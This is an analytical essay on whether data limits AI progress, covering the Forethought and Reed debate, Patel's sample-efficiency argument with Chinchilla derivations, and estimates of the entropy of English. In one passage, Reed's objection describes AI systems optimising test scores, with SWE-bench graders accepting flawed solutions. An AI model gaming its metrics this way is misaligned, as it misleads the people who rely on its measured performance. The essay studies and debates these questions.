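Even after an intelligence explosion, AI systems would have been trained mostly for AI research and would lack data on most jobs. Forethought responds that a learning algorithm can work in many fields, even when a network it trained in one field does poorly in others. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the learning algorithm AlphaZero mastered both games. Engineers developed the Transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, but people can also use it to learn string theory.

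AI researchers, human or artificial, could therefore look for a learning algorithm that needs few examples, develop it on coding and mathematics, and test it on very different digital tasks, such as World of Warcraft or old government computer systems. If it worked on all of those, they could do a final check on a few real-world tasks. They could collect the data for each job afterwards. A thousand people recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such records, but Forethought expects many to sell them for a high price, or to let an AI company use them to train a system reserved for the company that supplied them.

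The examples of transfer are real, but AlphaZero is an easier case than a language model. Unlike most jobs, chess and Go have exact rules and a definite result, so a computer can easily play millions of games and score each one correctly.

### The objection that skills need practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) bases an objection on this difference. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that this is why its abilities are so uneven. He cites the company Mechanize, which describes an engineer spending a week on a practice environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. For most work, companies have no data that would allow such practice. The web is full of advice on running a business or negotiating, but it has few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Programming is the main exception, because the code people publish is the work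 itself. Reed compares training a model for other jobs on today's text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

Reed argues that greater sample efficiency doesn't solve this problem, because a learner that needs a thousand times less data still needs some. He also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, because AI systems in a data centre could not tell whether they were improving at a job they had never seen done, and would end up optimising a test score. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as whether customers will want a new product. He concludes that AI will acquire most skills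 through slow and expensive use in the real economy, or through companies recreating parts of it themselves.

Forethought can accept much of this. Its plan requires only a network that learns each job quickly once the records arrive, not one that is already good at every job when it is deployed. This answers the objection about missing data, because nobody needs to have the data in advance. Reed replies that researchers could not tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

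The two sides therefore disagree about whether an algorithm developed almost entirely on digital tasks would learn unfamiliar real-world work from a small amount of experience. Both accept that trained networks transfer skills poorly and that AI will need some real-world data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which draws on interviews with Reed and Forethought's Tom Davidson, likewise attributes the disagreement to how much of this data AI would need. Davidson points to teenagers, who learn to drive in about 20 hours. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, developers would need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and such obstacles would add several years. He also thinks AI research depends on skills that nobody has recorded, which would delay the intelligence explosion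 as well as what follows it.

Reed's objection is strongest for work whose results take years to appear. Four months of recordings from a thousand people may add up to 300 years of experience, but they contain no project longer than four months from start to finish. They would show a manager's decisions but not which ones turned out well. Forethought's case is stronger for work that gives feedback within hours or days, where a fast learner could soon correct its mistakes.

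An explosion could also occur without settling the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues show that the narrow abilities that improve algorithms can accelerate while the broad abilities that the economy needs do not. A lack of data on ordinary work is one possible cause. Forethought itself expects abilities far from AI research to improve much more slowly during the explosion, and its argument relies on efficient learning to close the gap afterwards.

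## The view that the learning method is the limit, and the amount of text is not

Forethought's argument depends on researchers finding a learning algorithm that needs few examples. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that developers have come much closer to one. In his June 2026 essay, he treats sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to become competent at something, as one definition of intelligence. He suspects that models have improved mainly because developers train them on more and better data. If he is right, people have already written far more text than a good learner would need.

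Patel regards even reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. A model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, an automatic check finds the good ones, and training makes the model more likely to repeat them. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so companies also pay experts to write out examples. He mentions job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each such skill takes at least hundreds of experts, whereas a student may practise a textbook problem once or twice.

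He also notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. That makes sense if progress comes from data, because a competitor can collect a model's answers through its public interface but cannot see how it was trained. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) later found in small experiments that, over six years, better data had cut the compute needed for a given ability 12-fold, while better models had cut it 3.7-fold.

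### How many words a person and a model take in

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that gives

2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

or about 260 million tokens. He rounds this to 200 million. Leading models, he says, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is "close to a million fold" more.

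The true ratio is probably lower than a million. It is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of the two models it describes was trained on 33 trillion tokens, 165,000 times Patel's figure for a person. A ratio of a million would take about six times as much text.

Patel's figure for people holds up fairly well. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, started from recordings in which students spoke about 16,000 words a day, and assumed that they heard as many. They also worked out two extreme cases, a person who watches television constantly and one who reads quickly for 16 hours a day:

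| Source of language, up to age 20 | Words | Tokens (approx.) | DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 234 million | 290 million | 110,000 |
| Constant television | 545 million | 680 million | 48,000 |
| Constant reading | 2.1 billion | 2.6 billion | 13,000 |

Research on children gives similar or lower numbers. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a contest to train models on about as much language as a child gets, gives a figure of under 100 million words by age 13. By any of these counts, the model sees at least 10,000 times as much language as the person. A stock of 400 trillion tokens would be enough for two million people at Patel's rate.

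These ratios compare how much each learner takes in, which isn't quite the same as efficiency. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens also covers far more facts, languages and programming tools than any person knows, and nobody has shown that it would need all that text to match one adult. A fairer test would measure how much data each learner needs to reach the same level of skill.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) finds that children learn words more easily as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can learn "ibex" from a single trip to the zoo. The paper fits a statistical model to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as age to the power κ. If κ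 is 1, each hour of speech counts equally. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500 instead of 2.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' κ was about 1. This supports Patel's suspicion that people are on a different curve, at least at this small scale. Part of the difference may be physical, since older children also remember more and process speech faster. Frank's evidence comes from fitting curves to parents' reports, so it cannot show what causes the difference.

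### Why larger models would not close the gap

Patel argues that size alone would not let models learn from as little data as people do. Larger models do learn more from each token, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. But Patel notes that under the Chinchilla scaling law, even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed for the same loss only about tenfold.

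The exact factor is easy to derive. In a compute-optimal model, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the loss due to finite size is β/α times the loss due to finite data:

A/N^α = (β/α) × B/D^β

Adding the two terms gives the total loss above the floor:

L − E = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

If N becomes infinite, the size term disappears. A smaller training set, D′, then gives the same loss as before when

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

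B cancels, and rearranging gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, β/α is 0.2849/0.3392 = 0.840 and 1/β is 3.51, so the saving is 1.840^3.51, or about 8.5 times. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, β/α is 1.052 and 1/β is 2.734, so the saving is 2.052^2.734, or about 7.1 times. Neither result depends on the size of the original training set. If the model were only 20 times larger, to match the number of synapses in the brain, the saving would be about four times.

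Dividing 165,000 by 7.1 still leaves a gap of about 23,000 times. However, DeepSeek's model is far from compute-optimal. It activates only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so it trained on more than 600 tokens per active parameter, and a larger model would save more than the formula above predicts. If we treat DeepSeek's model as a dense model of 49 billion parameters, which probably exaggerates the effect, the refitted constants give a saving of about 77 times and leave a gap of about 2,000 times.

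The result also depends on the form of the scaling law. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that couples model size and data instead of adding their effects. On one collection of training runs, its errors when extrapolating to larger models were about a third as large as the Chinchilla formula's. In an extreme version, where only the larger of the two terms counts, a compute-optimal developer would save no data by adding parameters. A lower value of E tends to go with smaller exponents, which increase the saving. But to account for the whole factor of 165,000, both exponents would have to be about 0.06, and the measured ones are around 0.3.

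Readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected to using loss at all, because people predict the next token much worse than models do, and no person reaches the loss in this calculation. Another reader suggested that a model might suddenly become much better at learning new tasks once its loss falls below some threshold. The calculation cannot rule this out, because it covers only text prediction.

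Patel's calculation also doesn't cover other ways of training. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) speculates that networks with far more parameters than their data seems to require could generalise like people if trained with high learning rates and strong regularisation, which discourages memorising. If this worked, model size would matter much more than the calculation implies, but only because the training method had changed.

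### Evolution, the senses and learning within a prompt

Some people regard the hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind a newborn's brain as the human equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. *Lost in translation* gives a lower figure for the genome, at most about 6 billion bits (0.75 gigabytes), and a conservative figure of 10¹⁴ bits for the brain's synapses. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that each brain still learns its connections during life.

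But a genome can give an animal a head start without listing every connection in its brain. *A critique of pure learning* argues that genomes encode rules for wiring a brain, and that these rules, rather than an undiscovered learning algorithm, are the main reason animals function well so soon after birth. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used artificial networks to study how a small genome could specify a complex circuit, such as the one that lets a young spider build a web. A genome is therefore too small to encode an arbitrary set of weights, but it could still encode a useful set with a lot of regular structure.

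Ilya Sutskever gave a better reply in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He told Patel that evolution may well explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, since their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn these quickly too, they probably have a better general method of learning than models do. Patel adds that evolution can't explain why a model still needs so many examples of each new skill after pretraining.

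In the thread *The sample efficiency black hole* (crescit_eundo, 2026), a commenter called orbital-decay argued that people learn mathematics quickly today only because generations of mathematicians worked out the ideas, and that a caveman with the same brain would find it much harder. That is surely right, and it shows that the content of what a student learns from matters as well as the amount. But students get those ideas through lessons and books, which are already part of the 200 million tokens, and models can learn from the same books.

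People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including sensory experience would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, DeepSeek's model would have had only 330 times as much data as a person, so accepting this objection could shrink the gap more than accepting any other. He answers that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else, even though deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) likewise notes that blind children learn language largely without trouble, although it also cites research linking sight to faster language learning. These cases show that neither sight nor hearing is essential, but not that a person could do without all the senses at once, because blind people still hear and touch things,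 and deaf people still see.

Orbital-decay also argued that a person's learning should be compared with a model's learning within a prompt. A model can pick up a new programming language from a few examples in its input, with no further training. In this comparison, the trillions of tokens of pretraining correspond to evolution and culture, and models look about as efficient as people.

Models' ability to learn from a prompt is a good reason not to judge them only by their pretraining. But Frank points out that this ability usually appears only after a model has seen vastly more data than a child does. Prompts are also limited in length. *DeepSeek-V4* was trained on sequences of up to a million tokens, which at Patel's rate is about five weeks of a person's language. And what a model learns from a prompt doesn't change its parameters, so it is usually lost when the conversation ends, whereas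 a person who learns a programming language still knows it months later.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also want to change how AI learns, but they agree with the first view that human data is running short. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the sources that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They think AI should instead learn mainly from data that it generates by acting and observing the results, because such data gets better as the AI does.

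Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a system that writes mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. They want to extend this method to long-running real-world tasks, with rewards based on measured results instead of a person's opinion of the AI's plan. A health assistant could be rewarded for changes in a user's resting heart rate and sleep over many months.

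AlphaProof needed little human data, but it worked through 100 million proofs, more than any mathematician ever has, so it was not a sample-efficient learner in Patel's sense. Silver and Sutton would make up for a shortage of text with an enormous amount of experience, while Patel wants a learner that needs little of either. Silver and Sutton's approach is therefore easiest to apply where experience is easy to generate in large amounts, as in formal proofs. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered games and simulations but not open-ended problems, and that training on human text gave AI its breadth. They expect agents that can use computers and learn from many kinds of reward to combine that breadth with the mastery of the earlier systems.

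Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build AI without human text. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describes the method as reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. If this produced a system with broad abilities, it would show that human text is a shortcut to such systems but isn't necessary for building them.

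### Sutskever on what is missing

Sutskever calls for a return to research because he believes models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then make more.

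Sutskever thinks a better value function, which estimates during a task how well it is going, could help. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong before the game ends. But in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until it gets a score at the end. Sutskever said teenagers learn to drive quickly partly because they can already tell how badly they are driving. However, he expects a value function only to save time, and he thinks the deeper problem is generalisation. He said he had ideas about that but could not discuss them publicly.

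He takes human learning as proof that a better method exists, though he adds that neurons may do more computation than people think. Since the interview, he has clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

### What this view predicts

Patel's argument implies that another 400 trillion tokens of text would make models more knowledgeable but leave them nearly as slow to learn anything new. It also implies that a developer with the right learning method could match today's best models using a small fraction of their text. Neither of the other two views depends on the second claim, although Forethought hopes for a learner that needs that little text.

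If Patel is right, each new skill will still need its own experts, examples and practice tasks until someone finds such a method, however large the models become. One could test this by tracking how much expert work it takes to teach a model an unfamiliar job. If that amount fell quickly as ordinary models grew, Patel would be wrong about what limits them.

Revenue is a poor test of this view, because Patel agrees that inefficient learners can be very profitable. A company pays to teach a model a skill once and can then use it in billions of sessions. Patel would also bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because he expects AI to complement their work. This bet is a weak test too, because AI could complement their work and raise demand whether or not models have learned to learn.

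A new learning method could also make progress much less smooth. Sutskever imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. Many copies could learn different jobs at once and, as Patel suggested to him, pool what they learned. Abilities could then rise quickly even if people wrote no new text. According to Patel, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find the better method. In his June essay, he left open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could find it.

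## How much information English carries, from Shannon to language models

The Chinchilla scaling law includes a minimum loss, E, that neither more parameters nor more text can lower. If E is the true entropy of text, training on text can't improve a model's predictions past that point, even with unlimited data. Researchers had been estimating the entropy of English for about 70 years before the scaling law appeared. Their estimates have fallen from about 4 bits per letter to less than 1, and they still don't know whether the entropy is above zero.

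### Counting letters

Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, reduced English to 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.76 bits. Real letters are less surprising than that, and they become less surprising still to a reader who has seen the letters before them. Shannon measured this with what he called the N-gram entropy:

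F_N = −Σ p(b, j) log₂ p(j | b)

Here b is a block of N − 1 letters, j is the letter that follows it, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. Shannon used published frequency tables to calculate 4.03 bits for a reader with no context, 3.32 for one who knows the previous letter and about 3.1 for one who knows the previous two. The entropy of English is the value that F_N approaches as N grows.

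Counting longer blocks soon becomes impractical. There are 19,683 possible blocks of three symbols but about 200 trillion blocks of ten, and in 1951 nobody had frequency tables for blocks longer than three. Shannon got a little further by using word frequencies. He assumed that the nth most common word has probability 0.1/n, which gives 11.82 bits per word, or 2.14 bits per symbol if spaces count as symbols. This estimate still ignores how one word affects the next.

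### The guessing game

Shannon used a person in place of the tables, since English speakers know a great deal about which letters tend to follow which. The subject guesses the first letter of an unfamiliar passage until they get it right, then does the same for each letter that follows. The experimenter records how many guesses each letter took.

One of Shannon's passages began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The subject needed 15 guesses for the first letter of "reverse" and 17 for the *v*. But out of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and only 8 took more than five.

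The list of how many guesses the subject needed for each letter contains all the information in the passage. Shannon imagined giving the list to the subject's identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order. If the list gives 15 for a letter, the twin's fifteenth guess is the right one, so the twin can recover the whole passage letter by letter. The numbers are therefore another encoding of the passage, and they are much easier to analyse than letters because most of them are 1.

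In his main experiment, Shannon took 100 passages of 15 letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and asked a subject to guess the next letter, letting the subject consult frequency tables and a dictionary. In a separate test, the subject knew the preceding 100 letters. The first guess was right 60 times out of 100 with 14 letters of context, and 80 times out of 100 with 100 letters.

### From guesses to bounds

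Let q_i be the share of letters that took i guesses. Shannon proved that, for a subject who always guesses the likeliest remaining letter,

Σ i (q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i ≤ F_N ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

Suppose a subject predicts 40 letters and gets 24 right on the first guess, 8 on the second, 2 on the third, 2 on the fourth, and one each on the fifth, sixth, seventh and eighth. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05, and 0.025 for each of the last four guesses, the same as in a diagram in Shannon's paper.

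The upper bound is the entropy of the guess numbers, calculated as if each number had nothing to do with the context:

0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 2 × 0.05 × 4.32 + 4 × 0.025 × 5.32 ≈ 1.87 bits

The lower bound comes from the most favourable situation that could have produced the same counts. In that situation, every context leaves a certain number of letters equally likely and rules out the rest:

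| Possible next letters | Share of contexts | Bits needed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |

The total is 1.10 bits. These contexts reproduce the counts. For instance, the first guess is always right in the first row, half the time in the second, a quarter in the third and an eighth in the fourth, so it is right 0.6 of the time overall.

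The entropy is therefore between 1.10 and 1.87 bits. Collecting more guesses would make the shares more accurate but would not close the gap between these bounds, because guess numbers show which letter the subject thought most likely but not how confident they were.

The formula gave 1.2 to 2.1 bits per letter for the Jefferson passages with 14 letters of context, and 0.6 to 1.3 bits with 100. Shannon summed this up as roughly one bit per letter and noted that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess.

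These bounds are uncertain. The proof of the lower bound assumes a perfect guesser, and Shannon had only rough calculations to suggest that a human would be good enough. He also had very little data, since his only subject was his wife, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). Ren and colleagues repeated the game online with 683 people, who made almost 173,000 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their estimates of the upper bound from random samples of 100 sessions mostly fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits. These estimates were on average 0.07 bits too low, because small samples miss some of the rare letters that take many guesses. Using the 1,000 best sessions and extrapolating to unlimited context, they estimated an upper bound of 1.22 bits.

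### Betting in place of guessing

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, found a way to measure confidence as well. Their subjects started with some imaginary capital and divided it among the 27 symbols before each letter. The stake on the correct symbol paid 27 for 1, and the other stakes were lost. A subject who puts a fraction q on the correct symbol therefore multiplies the capital by 27q. If the capital grows from 1 to S_n over n letters, the entropy estimate is

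log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S_n

This estimate equals the average of −log₂ q, where q is the share of capital bet on the correct symbol. That average is the cross-entropy used as a language model's loss. If a subject always puts 40% on the correct symbol, the capital grows 10.8-fold with each symbol, and the estimate is 4.75 − 3.43 = 1.32 bits. The best strategy is to bet in proportion to the true probabilities. On a long enough text, a subject who knew them would arrive at the entropy itself rather than an upper and a lower bound.

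Twelve people bet on 75 characters from the same biography of Jefferson, and their estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Combining their bets gave 1.25. On 220 characters of another book, two people reached 1.26 and 1.30. The method is laborious. Each of the twelve spent about five hours on the 75 characters, and when Ren and colleagues tried a similar game online, most participants gave up before the end.

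### Language models as predictors

A computer can assign probabilities to millions of characters, which would be impractical for a person. At IBM, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues built a word-trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it (*An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, 1992). They collected 583 million words of news, office letters, court depositions, parliamentary debates and fiction, and counted how often each word followed each pair of words. When a pair was rare or missing, the model relied more on how often a word followed the single previous word, or on how common the word was overall.

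Brown and colleagues tested their trigram model on the Brown Corpus, nearly six million characters from 500 American documents, and got 1.75 bits per character. Predicting the words accounted for 1.61 bits, and the rest came from spelling unknown words, capital letters and spacing. The result is higher than Shannon's partly because the model had to predict all 95 printable characters instead of 27. But Brown and colleagues also thought people would probably do better than the model, and called the trigram idea "almost moronic" as linguistics.

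Any such result is an upper bound on the entropy because, as with the biased coin earlier, every error in the estimated probabilities raises the cross-entropy. The result alone doesn't show how much of it is real uncertainty and how much is the model's error. Some of that error can come from text that is predictable in principle but hard to work out. If a text gives a very large number and then its prime factors, the factors have no entropy given the number, but a model that cannot factor the number will assign them a very low probability.

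The bound is valid only if the model was built without knowledge of the test text. Otherwise, as Brown and colleagues pointed out, one could build a model that assigns probability 1 to the test text, for a cross-entropy of zero. Even limiting the model's vocabulary to words that occur in the test text would lower the result unfairly. Keeping the test text out of the training data was easy in 1992, but it is much harder now that developers train on a large part of the web, which contains copies of most well-known texts.

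Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *LLMZip* when they tested LLaMA-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model. On a million tokens of Wikipedia, reduced to lower-case letters and spaces, its cross-entropy was only 0.709 bits per character. But Wikipedia seems to have been part of its training data, so they called the result optimistic. They then tested the model on a book of Texas legends, prepared the same way, that Project Gutenberg had posted in May 2023, a few months after the model's release. The result was 0.842 bits per character.

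| Tokens of context | Wikipedia (bits per character) | Newly posted book (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.914 | 1.092 |
| 127 | 0.751 | 0.897 |
| 255 | 0.724 | 0.862 |
| 511 | 0.709 | 0.842 |

A fairly small amount of memorised text could explain the difference. If the Wikipedia sample was as hard to predict as the book, and the model had memorised 16% of it perfectly, the average would be about 0.71. Encyclopedia articles may also be easier to predict than folklore, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects. The book is the safer test, but it dates from 1924, and parts of it may have been online before.

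The table also helps explain why estimates have fallen since Shannon. In the book, 31 tokens are about 137 characters, close to the 100 letters that Shannon's subject saw. With that much context, the estimate from LLaMA-7B was 1.09 bits per character, within Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3. Giving the model more context lowered the estimate to 0.84, which accounts for more than half of the drop from Shannon's upper bound. The comparison is rough because the texts are different.

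### Chinchilla's floor in bits per character

The irreducible loss of 1.69 nats per token in the original Chinchilla fit is 0.61 bits per character if a token has four characters (1.69 × 1.443 ÷ 4). But token length varies with the text and the software that splits it. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) found averages from 3.6 to 4.8 characters per token across four models and nine collections of text. Stories averaged about four. Wikipedia's simplified English edition averaged about 4.4, which makes the irreducible loss 0.55 bits per character. The full range of averages gives 0.68 to 0.51 bits per character.

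This is close to Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 but doesn't confirm it, because the 1.69 is an extrapolation and every model in the experiments had a higher loss. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit moved the floor to between 0.60 and 0.66 bits per character at the same two token lengths, even though they trained no new models.

Even a perfect fit would give the floor only for one particular mixture of text and for models that process a limited stretch of it at a time. If a character depends on something outside that stretch, the model cannot use the connection, and the fitted floor includes the resulting uncertainty as if it were irreducible. The size of this effect depends on how much a reader can still learn from text very far back.

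### Whether the entropy keeps falling

In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg, a German engineer, argued that people had misread Shannon's experiment. Shannon's bounds seemed to level off at around 100 letters. Hilberg thought that the data also fitted a total entropy that grows only as the square root of the length of the text:

H(n) ≈ c√n

The average per character is then c/√n, which approaches zero as n grows. A text 100 times as long would hold only ten times as much information, and a reader who had seen enough of it could predict the rest almost perfectly.

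The evidence for this was slight. Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, recounts that Hilberg had seen about a dozen points that lay roughly on a straight line. None of them went beyond 100 characters, as the same author notes in a later paper, *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025). Most researchers now use a weaker version:

H(n) ≈ hn + An^β, with β between 0 and 1

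Dividing by n gives an average of h + An^(β−1) bits per character. As the text gets longer, the second term shrinks and the average approaches h, the entropy rate, which may be above zero. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes Hilberg's original claim as too strong. In *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016) compressed very large collections of text and extrapolated the results. They concluded that human languages have positive entropy rates, about 20% lower than the estimates without extrapolation.

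Such extrapolation depends heavily on the choice of formula. Ren and colleagues could fit their data from human guesses, for contexts of up to 70 characters, reasonably well with a formula that has no lower limit above zero, so they did not rule out an entropy rate of zero. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) also treats whether the rate is zero as an open question.

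### Measurements on longer texts

Language models can extend Shannon's game far beyond 100 letters. Scheibner and colleagues used three published models with one to eight billion parameters and trained a fourth. They measured the code length, the average number of bits per character that a model needs to encode the actual next token. Their texts included web pages, Wikipedia, BBC news, stories and poetry.

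With 100 characters of context, the code length on web pages was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested, with no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost exactly. Part of the decline came from a growing share of tokens that the models could predict with near certainty. Poetry was harder to predict at every context length, and its curve seemed to level off.

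The decline is much slower than Hilberg expected. His formula implies that the entropy at 10,000 characters is a tenth of the entropy at 100, and none of the models came near that. Still, a continued decline means that text thousands of characters back can help predict the next word.

Memorisation could produce a similar curve, because more context helps a model recognise a page it saw in training. Two further checks make memorisation unlikely to be the whole explanation. Scheibner and colleagues included dated news articles, some of them too recent for the models to have trained on. They also looked for connections in the text without a model, by counting pairs of characters a fixed distance apart. On web pages, knowing one character still gave a little information about another character thousands of positions away.

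Such connections don't have to involve details, because a long passage may simply make the topic and style clearer, which it could do with its words in any order. Scheibner and colleagues think this is possible, but point out that the uncertainty left once the topic is known would have to be very small, less than half a bit per character.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) made the longest measurements so far in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, using books and scientific papers of about 131,000 tokens each. The code length of all four models fell over the whole range as the models were given more earlier text. They also cut the earlier text into chunks and shuffled all but the nearest one. Shuffling made the earlier text less useful for prediction, so the order of distant passages seems to matter as well as the topic. Part of this effect may have come from giving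 the models an unusual kind of text.

Lufkin and colleagues found that each doubling of the context from C to 2C saves an amount proportional to C^−η, with η between 0.27 and 0.38. At η = 0.3, each doubling saves about 19% less than the previous one. Savings that shrink like this have a finite total, because

0.81 + 0.81² + 0.81³ + … ≈ 4.3

If each doubling saved 19% less than the one before, all later doublings together would save only about 4.3 times as much as the latest one. For LLaMA-7B and the book of legends, the doubling from 255 to 511 tokens saved 0.020 bits, so later doublings would save about 0.09 bits in total, and the code length would approach 0.75 bits.

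That 0.75 combines figures from different models and books, and a better model would get a lower number. But it shows that a curve can fall forever and still have a floor well above zero. If the floor were zero at the same η, each doubling would remove 19% of the whole remaining code length, but LLaMA's last doubling removed about 2%. Lufkin and colleagues deliberately chose measures that do not depend on the floor, so their results do not show where it is.

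### Deriving one bit from the structure of a text

These measurements don't explain why English carries about one bit per character, as Shannon estimated, rather than three or a tenth. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) look for the reason in how texts divide into parts. A story consists of a few episodes, each episode of a few events, and so on down to single words. Their model represents a text as a tree in which each part splits into at most K smaller parts.

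Their theory assumes that all ways of splitting a part are equally likely. A part with n tokens can be split into K chunks, some of which may be empty, in

Z_K(n) = (n + K − 1)! / (n! (K − 1)!)

ways. With 100 tokens and K = 4, there are 176,851 ways, so the first split alone has an entropy of about 17 bits. Each chunk then splits in the same manner, and the entropies add up. For long texts, the total grows in proportion to the number of tokens, at a rate that depends only on K.

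To find K for real texts, Zhong and colleagues had language models repeatedly divide 925 Reddit stories into coherent chunks, down to single tokens. They compared the chunk sizes in a sample of the stories with the theory's predictions, and K = 4 fitted best. At K = 4 the theory gives about 2.5 nats per token, close to the loss of 2.56 that a 70-billion-parameter model had on the same stories. At three to four characters per token, 2.5 nats per token is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which agrees with Shannon's estimate.

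The agreement is impressive because the team chose K from the chunk sizes, not the entropy. It also held roughly for other kinds of text. The best K was 2 or 3 for children's stories and 6 for modern poetry, and the models' loss rose in the same order. Zhong and colleagues suggest that K reflects how many ideas a reader must keep in mind at once.

A tree records only where a text divides, so two stories with identical trees may not share a single word. The theory doesn't cover word choice, grammar or facts about the world, so it is unclear why the entropy of the trees nearly equals the entropy of the words. Zhong and colleagues claim only that structure accounts for a major part of the words' entropy. Language models also made the trees, so some of the pattern may come from the models.

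Because the theory applies the same splitting rule at every scale, it implies a fixed entropy rate above zero, which conflicts with Hilberg's original claim. The stories were at most about 2,500 tokens long, too short to test whether the rule holds for book-length texts. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, starts from randomly generated grammars and also reproduces how prediction improves with context. Depending on their settings, these grammars can have an entropy anywhere from the maximum down to almost zero, so De Giuli's theory doesn't require a minimum entropy rate above zero.

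### What follows if there is no floor

If the entropy rate of English were zero, no loss would be irreducible. A model could always improve by using more of the preceding text, and the E in the Chinchilla formula would reflect only how much text the models could read at once.

In practice this would help less than it seems to. If the code length fell towards zero as C^−0.3, halving it would take about ten times as much context. Going from half a bit per character at 10,000 characters to an eighth of a bit would take a million characters, which is longer than most novels. The average web page has only about 7,000 characters. Most training text is in documents too short for such gains, so the loss on it would have a floor even if the loss on an infinitely long book would keep falling towards zero.

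A zero rate would also mean that a long text adds less new information as it goes on. Under Hilberg's formula, the second half of a book adds only 41% as much information as the first half. Multiplying a fixed rate by the number of characters in all human writing would therefore overestimate the information it contains, at least for long works.

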